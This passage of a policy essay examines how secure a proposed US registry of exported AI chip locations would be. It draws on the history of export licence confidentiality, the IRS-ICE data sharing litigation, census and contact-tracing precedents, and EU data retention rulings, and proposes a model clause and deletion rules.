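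Sharing data with allies would make sense for chips, because a customs officer in Singapore who has the serial numbers of a missing shipment could stop it at the port. But the national security test is broad. An intelligence agency could say that it needs the Johor tenant list for national security, and it would probably be right. A trade official might try the same argument, since Section 232 tariffs also rest on national security. A separate exception allows disclosure of information relevant to "any administrative or judicial action or proceeding", even if the proceeding is not about investment.

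### Three limits that gave way

Singapore's contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, recorded which people had been near each other so that officials could warn anyone exposed to Covid-19. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said that the data would be used only for contact tracing. But on 4 January 2021 Tan told parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code allowed the police to obtain any data, including TraceTogether data, for a criminal investigation (*Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used for Criminal Investigations*, 2021). The police had already asked for the data in a murder case, as Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) later confirmed.

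Balakrishnan told parliament the next day that he "had not thought of the CPC" when he made the promise, according to Mothership (2021). Within the week, the government admitted its error in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2021). It then passed a bill as an urgent measure, and the new limits took effect on 1 March.

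According to Smart Nation Singapore's summary, the new law bars the police from using the Criminal Procedure Code or any other written law to obtain personal contact-tracing data, except for seven categories of serious crime. These include murder, kidnapping, serious sexual offences and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty. The headline of Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) presents this as a new power for the police, while the Foreign Ministry described it to the United Nations as a limit on powers they already had. The ministry's description is legally correct, but people who had downloaded the app because of the minister's promise still had less privacy under the law than he had offered.

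The promise in Singapore failed without any disobedience, because the police power was in a statute and the promise was not. A Commerce Department assurance about chip data could fail the same way, since the Chip Security Act's savings clause leaves other enforcement powers intact.

The law governing the 1940 US census confined answers to statistical uses, and President Franklin Roosevelt assured the public that officials would not disclose information about individuals. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau used the answers to count Japanese Americans in small areas, in some cities down to single blocks. The law allowed these counts because they were statistics and named nobody. The Army used them in planning the removal of more than 100,000 people from the West Coast.

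The Census Bureau later disclosed names. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce give the department's records to any agency that requested them for the conduct of the war, notwithstanding any other law. In 2007 the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson reported archival evidence that in August 1943 the bureau had given the Treasury, which ran the Secret Service, the names, addresses and other details of 79 Japanese Americans in the Washington area. The wartime power expired in 1947, and the earlier confidentiality rules applied again.

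The census limit failed twice. Its wording left small-area totals unprotected, and a later law then overrode it. The same could happen to a chip registry, which the same department would hold. In a war over Taiwan, Congress could allow other uses of the registry's data by passing a single sentence. No drafter today can prevent that, because one Congress cannot bind the next, but a drafter can tell courts not to read a vaguely worded later law as lifting the limit.

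America's protection for tax data is much more detailed. Congress passed section 6103 of the tax code in 1976, after the White House had tried to use tax information against people on its "enemies list". Tax information is confidential unless one of the section's exceptions applies. The relevant exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may give another agency certain information if the agency requests it in writing and gives the person's name and address, the tax period, the legal basis of the investigation and the reason the information is relevant. The recipients must be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation and may use the information only for it.

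An agency must supply a taxpayer's address to get one from the IRS. Bramwell (2026) explains in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* that the rule exists so that the government can open tax records only for people it has already identified. An agency with an old address can ask for the current one, but it may not send in a list of names to see what comes back.

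For years the IRS told agencies that it would reject requests for an address alone. But in April 2025 it agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) addresses for criminal investigations of people who had stayed after a final order of removal. Immigrant groups sued, and the first ruling went against them. In February 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington held in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (Edwards, 2026) that the exception plainly covers addresses, as long as the request is valid. The IRS could drop its earlier protection for addresses because that protection was never in the statute's wording, and the manuals in which the IRS had taken the opposite view were not binding law.

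In the summer of 2025, ICE sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS returned 47,289 addresses, or just under 4 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that the IRS did not check the address ICE had supplied for 42,695 of the people whose addresses it returned. It compared only their names and tax numbers with its own records. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a postal code, and some entries read "Unknown Address". One ICE employee received all the results.

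Government lawyers argued that an official could be personally and directly engaged in an investigation that began with a broad look at the data. In November 2025, in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument and suspended the policy. She held that someone who merely relays the data to colleagues is not personally and directly engaged in the investigation. Her order bound only the IRS, because ICE was not a party to the case. In February 2026, a court in Massachusetts issued a separate order that barred ICE from using the addresses it already had.

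Later that month Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", as Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) reports. The IRS estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the 47,289 people, or at most about 2,400, had potentially incomplete addresses in ICE's file. Both figures can be right, because the judge counted every address the IRS released without the required check, while the IRS estimated how often a check would have found a problem.

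The appeals court in Washington upheld her order on 8 September 2026. It held that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. It also told the government that any complaint about hindering investigations was one for Congress. The government still maintains that the law authorises the sharing, and is also appealing against the Massachusetts order. The judges in that appeal seemed unconvinced at a hearing in October, repeatedly suggesting that the government's reading could open nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

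The tax limit therefore failed mainly because the IRS did not follow it, whether or not anyone there intended to break the law. Its detailed conditions were its best feature because they made violations easier to identify. A judge can count requests that lack an address, but would find it much harder to count breaches of the outbound investment law's "appropriate confidentiality" requirements. But ICE already had the addresses by the time any court acted, and a court order cannot erase what officials have learned.

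### A model clause for chip location data

A clause for the Chip Security Act could combine the parts that worked:

> (1) "Chip location data" means any record that the government obtains under this Act or the Export Control Reform Act showing where an exported chip is, who holds it or who uses it. It includes every copy of the record and every figure derived from it.
>
> (2) A holder of chip location data may use it only to find out whether someone has unlawfully diverted a chip, and to act against whoever did so, including by refusing a licence.
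>
> (3) The Secretary may give the data to another agency, or to a foreign government that has agreed in writing to obey this section, only for a use in paragraph (2). The request must name the chip or company concerned, the grounds for suspicion and the officials who will use the data. The recipient may not pass it on.
>
> (4) Nobody may obtain, seize or use the data under any other law, whenever enacted, unless that law refers to this section by number.
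>
> (5) The Secretary may disclose what is necessary to prevent death or serious injury, or what Congress, a court or an inspector general needs to check compliance with this section.

Paragraph (4) would have to replace the savings clause in the June text, which has the opposite effect. A later Congress could still override paragraph (4), but courts would have a reason to look for a clear decision to do so. The proposed clause has no list of serious crimes like Singapore's, because a chip's location will rarely help to solve a murder and each crime on the list would give the police another reason to ask for the data.

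In the Johor example, BIS would have to refuse the American intelligence agency's request for the tenant list, because the agency is not searching for diverted chips. If BIS suspected one of the start-ups of smuggling, the agency could request that company's records to help trace the chips, but it could not have the whole list or add what it received to its general files. Since the agency's files are secret, an outsider would have trouble telling whether it had complied. The clause also would not apply if the agency got the same names by spying on the data centre, because the government would not have obtained them under either act.

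The trade negotiator wants only totals, but the clause covers those too, because paragraph (1) includes derived figures. The clause would also stop Commerce officials from using the registry in a tariff investigation. The drawback is that officials could use registry data against smugglers but not to support the import restrictions that BIS threatened in November. Congress could add that use to the list, but it would have to do so openly. The negotiator could still find out how many licence applications are pending for Malaysia, since the clause covers only chips that have already been exported.

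The Malaysian tax authority would get no data from the US government, because estimating a company's income has nothing to do with diversion. It could still seek the records from the operator, because an American statute can't override Malaysian law. Widening the definition to cover the operator's records would stop the operator from using its own customer list for billing. Only Malaysia could keep those records from its tax inspectors, and it has little reason to do so.

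## How confidentiality of US export licensing records has worked

Congress has not passed a clause like that one for chip data. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, the registry would be covered by section 1761(h) of ECRA, which already covers the licence applications and tenant lists that BIS holds. American export control law has had some version of this confidentiality rule since 1949, so there is a long record of who has gained access to the files.

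### What section 1761(h) covers

The clause, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), requires that the files "be withheld from public disclosure" unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing them is "in the national interest". The protected files include licence applications, licences, evidence from investigations, and anything companies submit under reporting or record-keeping rules. They also include information the government obtains in connection with an international agreement, which would probably cover location data that Malaysia supplied under a chip deal. The clause doesn't define the national interest, and the Secretary doesn't have to warn a company before releasing its file.

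The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction over export controls can demand any of this information. The committee may not disclose what companies filed in confidence unless the full committee determines that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest.

The rest of the clause requires agencies that enforce export controls to exchange any licensing and enforcement information "necessary to facilitate enforcement efforts", and allows other agencies to receive it "on a case-by-case basis". Congress exempted census records and tax returns from this exchange, and could exempt chip locations by adding a line. Otherwise, the sharing rules would apply to the registry along with the confidentiality rules.

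No part of the clause restricts what an official may use a file for.

### A rule written with competitors in mind

The gap stems from the problem Congress was trying to solve in 1979. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 3 allows an agency to withhold records that another statute specifically keeps secret. In the 1970s the American Jewish Congress asked Commerce for reports from exporters whom foreign buyers had pressed to join boycotts. Commerce refused under the export control law of 1969, which covered all "information obtained" under it. In 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington held that such a broad rule did not qualify for Exemption 3, because Congress had not specified which kinds of information to protect.

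Congress responded with section 12(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)* reproduces. For information that the government obtained after June 1980, section 12(c) required secrecy only if the information concerned a licence application. The secrecy of other information depended on other statutes. Members of Congress worried mainly that rival firms would see exporters' information. One congressman pointed out that the export forms asked for customers' names and prices, and Senator Hatch thought licence applications were what exporters least wanted their competitors to see. Keeping the files from the public was enough to address that worry, without a limit on how the information could be used.

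ECRA replaced the 1979 act in 2018 and extended its confidentiality rule to reports, record-keeping and enforcement. This matters for chips because some companies, such as those that use the November rule's exemption for American-owned data centres, will report to BIS without applying for a licence. ECRA's section 1761(h) plainly covers such reports, whereas a journalist could have argued that section 12(c) of the 1979 act did not.

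### How the secrecy held up in court

Since 1979, requesters have rarely succeeded by disputing the clause's wording. In 1987, an appeals court in California held that it covered even the names of licence applicants. Their better argument was that the clause had expired. Congress had made the 1979 act temporary to make itself review export controls regularly, but repeatedly failed to renew it on time. By 2003 the act had lapsed six times, once for six years. Each time, the president declared an emergency and kept the controls in place by executive order, which is not the statute that Exemption 3 requires.

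Two Florida newspapers, the *St. Petersburg Times* and the *Tampa Tribune*, made this argument over licences for exports to Cuba. They wanted the names of the licence holders from 1996 to 1999 and the goods each could export. RCFP's *Export license holders no longer secret, court holds* (2000) reports that a federal judge in Tampa agreed with them in June 2000. That autumn, Congress renewed the act for a period with less than a year left to run. In January 2001 the appeals court reversed the judge's ruling. Hull (2001), in *Times Publishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce*, reasoned that Congress had always wanted these records kept secret and had given the president the power to keep the system running. She wrote that it would be "truly nonsensical" to protect applications from before and after the gap while releasing identical ones from during it.

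The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, made a much broader request in July 1999. It asked for the records of every application since January 1995 to export goods with both civilian and military uses to China, India, Israel, Pakistan or Russia, including the buyer, the value and each agency's advice on whether to approve the sale. Commerce sent totals for each country and withheld most of the detail. A divided appeals court in Washington sided with Commerce in January 2003. The majority opinion, *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (Rogers, 2003), relied on much the same reasoning as the Florida case. Judge Randolph dissented, saying the majority treated the legislative history of an expired statute as good law.

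Randolph has the better reading of Exemption 3, which Congress had tightened in 1976 so that legislators rather than officials would decide what stays secret. A trial judge in California later took the same view. EFF, a digital rights group, had asked for applications to export "surreptitious listening equipment", which is used mostly for wiretapping. It received two pages and sued in 2012. The judge held that Commerce could not withhold the applications under a statute that had expired in 2001, and ordered it to release them.

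Commerce appealed, and Congress changed the law before the appeals court ruled. In December 2014 it added a section to an act about transferring old warships to Mexico and Taiwan. The new section, set out in a letter to the court from Justice Department lawyer Koppel (2015), declared that section 12(c) "has been in effect from August 20, 2001". In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2015), the Ninth Circuit set aside the order to release the applications and sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether the new law applied retroactively.

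Two of the three trial judges who heard these cases ordered disclosure, but neither order survived appeal. The December 2014 fix was due to expire after four years, but Congress enacted ECRA four months before it did. ECRA has no expiry date, so a requester today could not argue that the law has lapsed. The chip registry would therefore be better protected from public disclosure than licence files were for most of the past thirty years.

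### What still reaches the public

Confidentiality is weaker for aggregate statistics. Commerce did not contest giving the Wisconsin Project country totals, and Congress has since written the distinction into law. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires a yearly report to two committees on applications to supply certain blacklisted companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The report must list the applicant, the goods, the end-user and its location, the value, and the decision. Section 1761(h) exempts these details from public disclosure, but not the aggregate statistics.

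A total can identify a single company if the market is small. If Commerce published quarterly figures for AI chips, and the Malaysian row showed one approved application for 100,000 chips, people in the industry would know which data centre it was for. Statistics offices often suppress any cell with too few companies in it to prevent this, but section 1761(h) has no such rule.

Congressional committees have also released details that Commerce would have withheld. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish licensing data that Commerce had given it in May. Malay Mail (2021) reports that the documents, which covered about six months, showed 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. The committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted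 Companies* describes a later release, which gave a combined figure for blacklisted companies in China in the first quarter of 2022. BIS had denied only 8 per cent of those companies' suppliers' licence applications.

These releases were lawful, since the full committee has the power to make them, and the public learned something important from them about how BIS applied its own blacklist. They also show that disclosure most exposes foreign customers that many in Washington distrust. The 2021 data named two such customers, and the figures made news because of those names. A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor would be in much the same position.

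### What the Justice Department decided in 1981

Other agencies have had a much easier time than journalists. The legal basis for this is an opinion of 24 August 1981 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. The department's lawyer for intelligence policy had asked whether the Secretary of Commerce could approve the routine release of export control information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies, with one general finding that this served the national interest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) went further. For most of the information, Commerce needed no such finding. The reasoning went as follows:

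1. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 lets one agency give another the information it has collected, provided that this is "not inconsistent with any applicable law". The act covers information that an agency gathers by putting the same questions, or the same record-keeping duties, to ten or more people. Licence forms meet that test.
2. According to a House committee's report on that act, a law that merely bars disclosure to the public is not inconsistent with sharing between agencies, unless the sharing would inevitably lead to publication.
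3. Section 12(c) is a law of that kind. Its text requires the government to withhold licence information from "public disclosure", and the debates in Congress were about competitors.
4. The agency that receives the information has to obey the same secrecy rules as Commerce, with the same penalties, so the exporter is still protected from the public.

The Paperwork Reduction Act does not cover, for example, records that an investigator demands from a single company, because it applies only when at least ten people are asked the same question. For such material, the opinion relied on the Secretary's power to release information to the whole public in the national interest, which it said must include the lesser power to release it to an agency. The Secretary could use this lesser power for a whole class of information at once, and the president could order the Secretary to do so. President Carter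 had already given such an order so that law enforcement and intelligence agencies could receive the information routinely.

The fourth step is the weak point because it stops the receiving agency from publishing the file but not from using it for another purpose. The opinion did not address that risk because section 12(c) did not address it. The opinion did note that the Privacy Act might be an obstacle where the records were about individuals, but that offers little protection to a data-centre company.

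### Does the reasoning carry over to ECRA?

Most of it does. Section 1761(h) uses the same words, "withheld from public disclosure", and the same national interest exception, and the sharing provision of the Paperwork Reduction Act is still law. Congress also included a statement of policy in ECRA that strongly favors sharing. Under paragraph (8) of that statement, in section 4811 of the U.S. Code, the export control system must allow "seamless access to and sharing of export control information" among the relevant national security and foreign policy agencies.

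The argument against relies on sharing rules that Congress added after the Justice Department wrote its opinion. Section 12(c) had none until December 1981, when Congress added the first. Congress expanded it in 1985 so that Commerce and the Customs Service would exchange files on request. Those rules only required more sharing, but ECRA's phrase "on a case-by-case basis" reads like a condition. A chip company's lawyer could argue that a standing feed of registry data to an agency without export enforcement powers is not case-by-case sharing. On that reading, the feed would be inconsistent with an applicable law, and the Paperwork Reduction Act would no longer authorise it.

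This argument is good but limited. It would not stop Commerce from handing over one company's file, or perhaps every file from one country, since ECRA does not define a "case". It also may not apply to the intelligence agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, the president relies on officials including the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy to run the system. The government could therefore argue that the Director's office is part of export control and not an outside recipient. If these arguments failed, the Secretary of Commerce could still make a general national interest finding, as in 1981.

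A company would also find it hard to get a court to settle the matter. It would first have to learn that Commerce had passed on its data, and would then face section 1762's limits on court challenges.

The rules have done almost nothing to keep licensing records from other agencies, and Congress mostly intended this. Several agencies have to read an application to decide whether to approve it, and an investigator tracing smuggled chips may need help from the FBI or intelligence agencies. An executive order reprinted in the U.S. Code formalised this cooperation in an export enforcement coordination centre. A Homeland Security official directs it, with deputies from Commerce and Justice, and the Director of National Intelligence assigns a full-time liaison. This is firm evidence that a channel exists, but it doesn't show how much licensing data has gone through it or whether anyone has used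 the data for something other than export control. Agencies don't publish such transfers, so the lack of known abuses is weaker evidence here than it would be for public leaks, which tend to become known.

### Arms licences and shipment filings

In two related regimes, the government has specified who may see the records, which gives some indication of what officials might do with chip data.

The State Department licenses weapons exports under the Arms Export Control Act. Section 38(e) of that act also keeps licence information confidential unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. But since 1996 the government has had to disclose the countries and the types and quantities of weapons for which it issues licences, unless the president decides otherwise. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress amended section 38(e) in 2022 to apply section 1761(h),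 so the Chip Security Act would not be the first law to do so.

Few people seem to request records that the arms rule protects. Agencies cited it 40 times in fiscal year 2025 when refusing public requests, compared with 2,884 times for the tax secrecy rule, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*. The State Department cited it only four of those times, and the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NASA cited it the other 36. At least four agencies therefore seem to hold arms licence information, although some of what NASA withheld may have come from its own exports.

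The State Department has also made the kind of general finding that the 1981 opinion allowed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of information*, furnishing licensing information to foreign governments "for law enforcement or regulatory purposes" is in the national interest. Those purposes need not relate to weapons. The department can therefore share its files with foreign police forces and regulators without deciding each time whether the national interest calls for it.

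When goods leave the United States, exporters submit electronic shipment filings to the Census Bureau. Section 301(g) of title 13 keeps these filings from the public. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Exemption 3 Statutes* cites court decisions from 1987 and 1993 as authority for withholding them. Ocean cargo is an exception because customs rules allow publication of ships' manifests, though a shipper can ask to have its name and address left out.

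Shipment filings, unlike licence files, have a stated use limit, but it permits almost any official use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* reserves the filings "solely for official purposes" and gives an open-ended list of those purposes. The list already includes detecting violations of export, customs, homeland security "and other laws", assessing threats such as money laundering, and analysing the effects of proposed trade agreements.

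The same regulation bars the exporter and its agents from giving the filings to foreign governments for any purpose, or to the US tax service for purposes unrelated to export control. The ban does not cover the government's own officials. They need authorisation to disclose filings, but the Secretary of Commerce can grant it in the national interest.

### Who could read the Johor file

Suppose the Malaysian owner of the hypothetical Johor data centre has applied for a licence to add chips, and has listed its tenants in the application. A rival cloud company in Singapore files a public request for the list. BIS refuses, and judging by the past 45 years, the refusal would very likely stand. The rival might get totals for Malaysia, which could reveal more than the Johor owner would like. The Chinese retailer's name could still become public if a congressional committee obtained the file and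 voted to release it.

The American intelligence agency would ask Commerce for the tenant list. It could cite the Director of National Intelligence's role in export control, case-by-case sharing or a national interest finding, and one of these would almost certainly be enough. The agency would have to keep the list from the public, which it would want to do anyway, but section 1761(h) would not stop it from using the list to choose hacking targets.

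A negotiator at the US Trade Representative's office has a slightly harder task, because that office doesn't enforce export controls and would have to rely on case-by-case sharing. A single negotiation with Malaysia appears to qualify for that. The shipment filings would be easier to obtain, because analysing a proposed trade agreement is a listed official use. They would show the quantity and price of the chips that American exporters had sent to Malaysia, but not any servers that went straight to Johor from a factory in Taiwan, which is one reason a negotiator might still prefer the registry.

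Only the Malaysian tax authority faces a real obstacle. The sharing rules in section 1761(h) cover American agencies but not foreign governments. Section 1905 of title 18 also makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's business secrets or income without legal authority, so an official could not share the file informally. The Secretary of Commerce could provide that legal authority by finding that disclosure is in the national interest. If the finding copied the State Department's wording for arms licences, "regulatory purposes" might well cover a tax audit, and the Johor owner would have no right to advance notice.

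## Rules on how long data may be kept

The agencies with lawful access to the Johor file could read it only while BIS still had it. A retention rule sets how long a holder must keep data and when the holder must delete it. Limits on use and disclosure depend on how officials, courts and legislators behave for as long as the data exists, but deletion still protects people if all of them later change their minds. The Census Bureau could give the Treasury names in 1943 because it still had the answers from 1940. Singapore's contact-tracing app erased each encounter from the phone after 25 days, so even with full legal powers the police could get no more than 25 days of contacts from a phone.

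Deletion doesn't prevent misuse before the deadline. An agency that copies the file every month will also build up the full history, however promptly BIS deletes its own copies. Deletion also destroys evidence, including evidence that might clear an innocent company, and it conflicts with export enforcement, which relies on old records.

### What exporters have to keep

US export rules set a minimum period for keeping records but no maximum. BIS's *Part 762*, the record-keeping part of the export regulations, requires companies to keep records for five years. The period runs from the latest of several events, including the export and any later re-export, transfer within a country or diversion that the company knows about. If a reseller exported a chip to Johor in January 2027 and knew that the buyer had transferred it to another Malaysian firm in January 2030, the reseller would have to keep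 the records until January 2035.

The required records include contracts, notes, correspondence and financial records, with a catch-all for other records "pertaining to" the transaction. The list does not mention automatic location checks. A company could argue that a check made years after the sale doesn't pertain to the export, but deleting the results on that basis would be risky because the rules cover known diversions, which the checks are supposed to detect.

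Companies could not solve the problem by keeping only a summary, because they must keep the original record or a complete reproduction of it. If the rules cover hourly checks, a monthly result can't replace them. BIS could easily fix this by exempting location checks that found nothing wrong. Part 762 already exempts 36 kinds of record, including a freight forwarder's vessel log.

These duties fall on companies. Federal records law covers the government's own copies and lets an agency destroy them only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. A BIS official who promised Malaysia prompt deletion would need such a schedule before deleting the data.

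The five-year period matches the government's usual time limit for bringing an export case, which may soon double. In April 2024 Congress extended the limit for violations of the main sanctions laws from five years to ten (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The Treasury's sanctions office then raised its own record-keeping period to ten years, according to Shipping Solutions, an export software company. A House bill announced in April 2026 would make the same change to the time limit for export control cases (Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie, *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026), as would a Senate proposal (Husted and Warner, *ECRA Statute of Limitations Extension*, 2026). The bills would extend only the time for bringing cases, but the Treasury's example suggests that BIS would then lengthen its record-keeping period too.

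Mackenzie argues that smugglers use shell companies and long-running schemes, which take years to unravel. This is a good reason to keep records of who bought and sold each chip, but a much weaker reason to keep every location check, because a timed signal doesn't identify the owner of a shell company.

Past use also matters under the November rule on remote access, because the rule covers changes of use after a sale. Morrison Foerster explains that this includes changes by firms that took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. An investigator therefore needs to know when a tenant crossed the threshold, which would appear in tenant records but not in location checks.

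### What hourly checks add up to

If a server in Singapore checks each of the 100,000 chips in the hypothetical Johor data centre once an hour, it creates 876 million records a year (100,000 × 24 × 365), or 4.38 billion over five years. If it deletes each record after 30 days, it holds 72 million at any time (100,000 × 24 × 30). Keeping only one pass-or-fail result per chip per month leaves 1.2 million records a year, or 6 million over five years.

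| What the holder keeps | Records held | What an investigator can reconstruct | What a spy can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hourly check for five years | 4.38 billion | The hour each chip stopped replying, and which others stopped with it | Every expansion, outage and maintenance shutdown in five years |
| Every hourly check for 30 days | 72 million | The same, if someone raises the alarm in time | The same, for the past month only |
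| One result per chip per month for five years | 6 million | Roughly which month a chip went missing | How the site grew from month to month |

Storage costs won't force anyone to delete the data. At an assumed 100 bytes per record, the full five-year history takes up 438 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive that a thief could carry out.

The number of records is also a poor guide to what they reveal. If a chip never moves and never misses a check, a spy would learn no more from its 8,760 records for the year than from a single line saying so. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location accuracy is about 20 miles at best. Five years of such readings could not show that a chip had moved from one building in Johor to another nearby. The sensitive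 information is the gaps left by missed checks and any telemetry that the server stores with each reading.

Suppose someone removes 512 chips at 2 a.m. on 3 March and sells them to a buyer in Shenzhen. With the full history, an investigator could see years later that all 512 stopped replying in the same hour, which suggests a removal or a power cut rather than ordinary faults. With the 30-day window, the hourly records would be gone after 2 April. With monthly results, when BIS finds out depends on what counts as a pass. If one good reply a month is enough, the chips pass in March and fail in April, and BIS finds out on 1 May.

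Thirty days is short compared with how long real cases last. In December 2025, federal prosecutors made public a case in which illegal exports of Nvidia chips had begun in October 2024. Investigators may have known about the exports long before the case became public, but a rule that relied on them noticing within a month would often fail.

An alarm doesn't require long storage, though. The server could flag any chip that sends no reply for 48 hours and keep its records while still deleting other chips' records. This would work for the 512 missing chips, since they can't reply correctly from Shenzhen.

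It would not work if the smuggler had extracted the chips' secret keys and left a computer in Johor to reply in their place. Every check would pass, and nobody would suspect anything until one of the chips turned up in China. The old reply times might then show when the switch happened, because the computer would probably reply slightly faster or slower than the chips did. This is the best argument for keeping a long history, but it doesn't require all 4.38 billion records. Storing each chip's typical reply time with its monthly result would date the switch to within about a month.

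Deletion would affect the three requests for the Johor file differently. An American trade negotiator wants to know how many chips Malaysia has now, so no retention rule would block that request. An American intelligence agency would lose the site's history but could still see its current tenants. The Malaysian tax authority would lose the most, because it would want to compare several years of power draw with the income the operator declared. It could still demand the operator's invoices, which Malaysian tax law requires the operator to keep for seven years.

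### Designing a deletion rule

A single retention period for all chip data would be too long for some records and too short for others. Records of passed checks could be deleted after 30 days, while failed checks and monthly results could be kept for five years. Records of each chip's owners should also be kept for five years from the last known transfer, as they are now. Later versions of the scheme may depend on these ownership records, because the June text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists monitoring "smuggling intermediaries" among the aims of those versions. Detailed telemetry need not reach the government unless BIS has grounds to suspect a particular site.

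Any deletion rule needs an exception for open cases, often called a hold, but the existing one is far too loose. Under Part 762, if BIS or any other government agency makes a "formal or informal request" for a record, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission. The hold has no end date and applies even after the five-year retention period is over, so a phone call from an official could stop the company from deleting any of the Johor file indefinitely. A better rule would require a written request that named the chips and the grounds for suspicion, and the hold would lapse after six months unless renewed. A hold on 512 chips would preserve 368,640 of the 72 million records in a 30-day window, or about 0.5%.

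Copies are harder to control because BIS and any agency it shared the file with may have backups. Officials will also have written reports and risk scores based on the file. A deletion rule that covers only "records" could leave all of these in place, so the rule should also cover derived data and require recipients to delete their copies on the same day as BIS. Finished investigation reports could arguably be kept, since a court may need them, but a risk score should be deleted no later than the data a company would need to challenge it.

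Nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists. Encryption offers a partial solution:

1. The server encrypts each chip's records for each day with a separate key.
2. It stores the keys in a secure device that does not let anyone copy them out.
3. After 30 days the device destroys the key. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable at once, including forgotten backups.
4. If there is a hold, the device spares only the keys for the chips named in it.

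The Johor site would need 3 million keys at a time, which a small computer could easily manage. An auditor could inspect the device and its log instead of searching every disk in the Commerce Department. But the method would not affect records that somebody has already decrypted and saved elsewhere.

The last choice is who stores the data. If Nvidia kept the location history and BIS could ask only about particular chips, an official could not browse the whole file or quietly match it against tariff records. A single break-in at BIS would also expose less data. But Nvidia would have its own commercial uses for the data, and courts and other agencies could demand it. Part 762 also gives BIS broad access to the records that companies must keep, and lets it designate other US officials to inspect them. Storing the data with the vendor therefore protects much less unless the vendor must delete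 it by a deadline and the government is limited in how much it may request.

### The rule in the EU's AI Act

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act has a general deletion duty that a chip law could borrow. Authorities applying the act may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers, and they must promptly delete data "no longer needed for the purpose for which it was obtained". The article covers information about AI systems, not exported chips. It has applied only since August 2025, so there is little evidence of how it works in practice.

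The wording's best feature is that a new purpose doesn't justify keeping the data. If BIS were bound by the same wording, an official could not keep the Johor file just because it might be useful in a tariff inquiry. The weakness is that the authority itself decides when it no longer needs the data. The clause sets no time limit in days and requires no proof of deletion. If the data were in a registry meant to trace smuggled chips, an official could plausibly say that every old record might still be needed. Adding a fixed maximum retention period to the purpose test would solve most of this problem.

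### How retention limits have held

Phone records raise many of the same issues as chip locations, and Europe has argued over them for years. A 2006 EU directive, passed after the bombings in Madrid and London, required member states to make phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. States could choose any period from six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland* on 8 April 2014.

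The court's main objection was that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to crime, and set no adequate limits on access. The court also criticised the retention period. The directive did not distinguish between types of data by their usefulness, and it gave no objective criteria for choosing a period between six and 24 months. It also did not ensure that companies would irreversibly destroy the data when the period ended.

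National laws based on the directive did not automatically become invalid when it did. The Swedish operator Tele2 stopped keeping the records, and the Swedish regulator ordered it to start again. In July 2014 Britain took only days to pass an emergency law that allowed retention for up to 12 months. In December 2016 the court decided the Swedish and British disputes together and ruled that states may not require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime. Britain had just replaced its emergency law with a new law that also allowed 12 months. In 2020 the court accepted general retention for a limited time where a state faces a serious threat to national security.

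A 2015 German law set shorter periods of ten weeks for most phone and internet records and four weeks for location data. The regulator stopped enforcing it in 2017, and in 2022 the Court of Justice found it incompatible with EU law because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about someone's private life. Ireland, where the original case began, kept its two-year rule for phone records until 2022, when it changed the law after losing again in the Court of Justice. Graham Dwyer, whom a jury had convicted of murder partly on retained phone data, brought that case. The Irish courts let his conviction stand.

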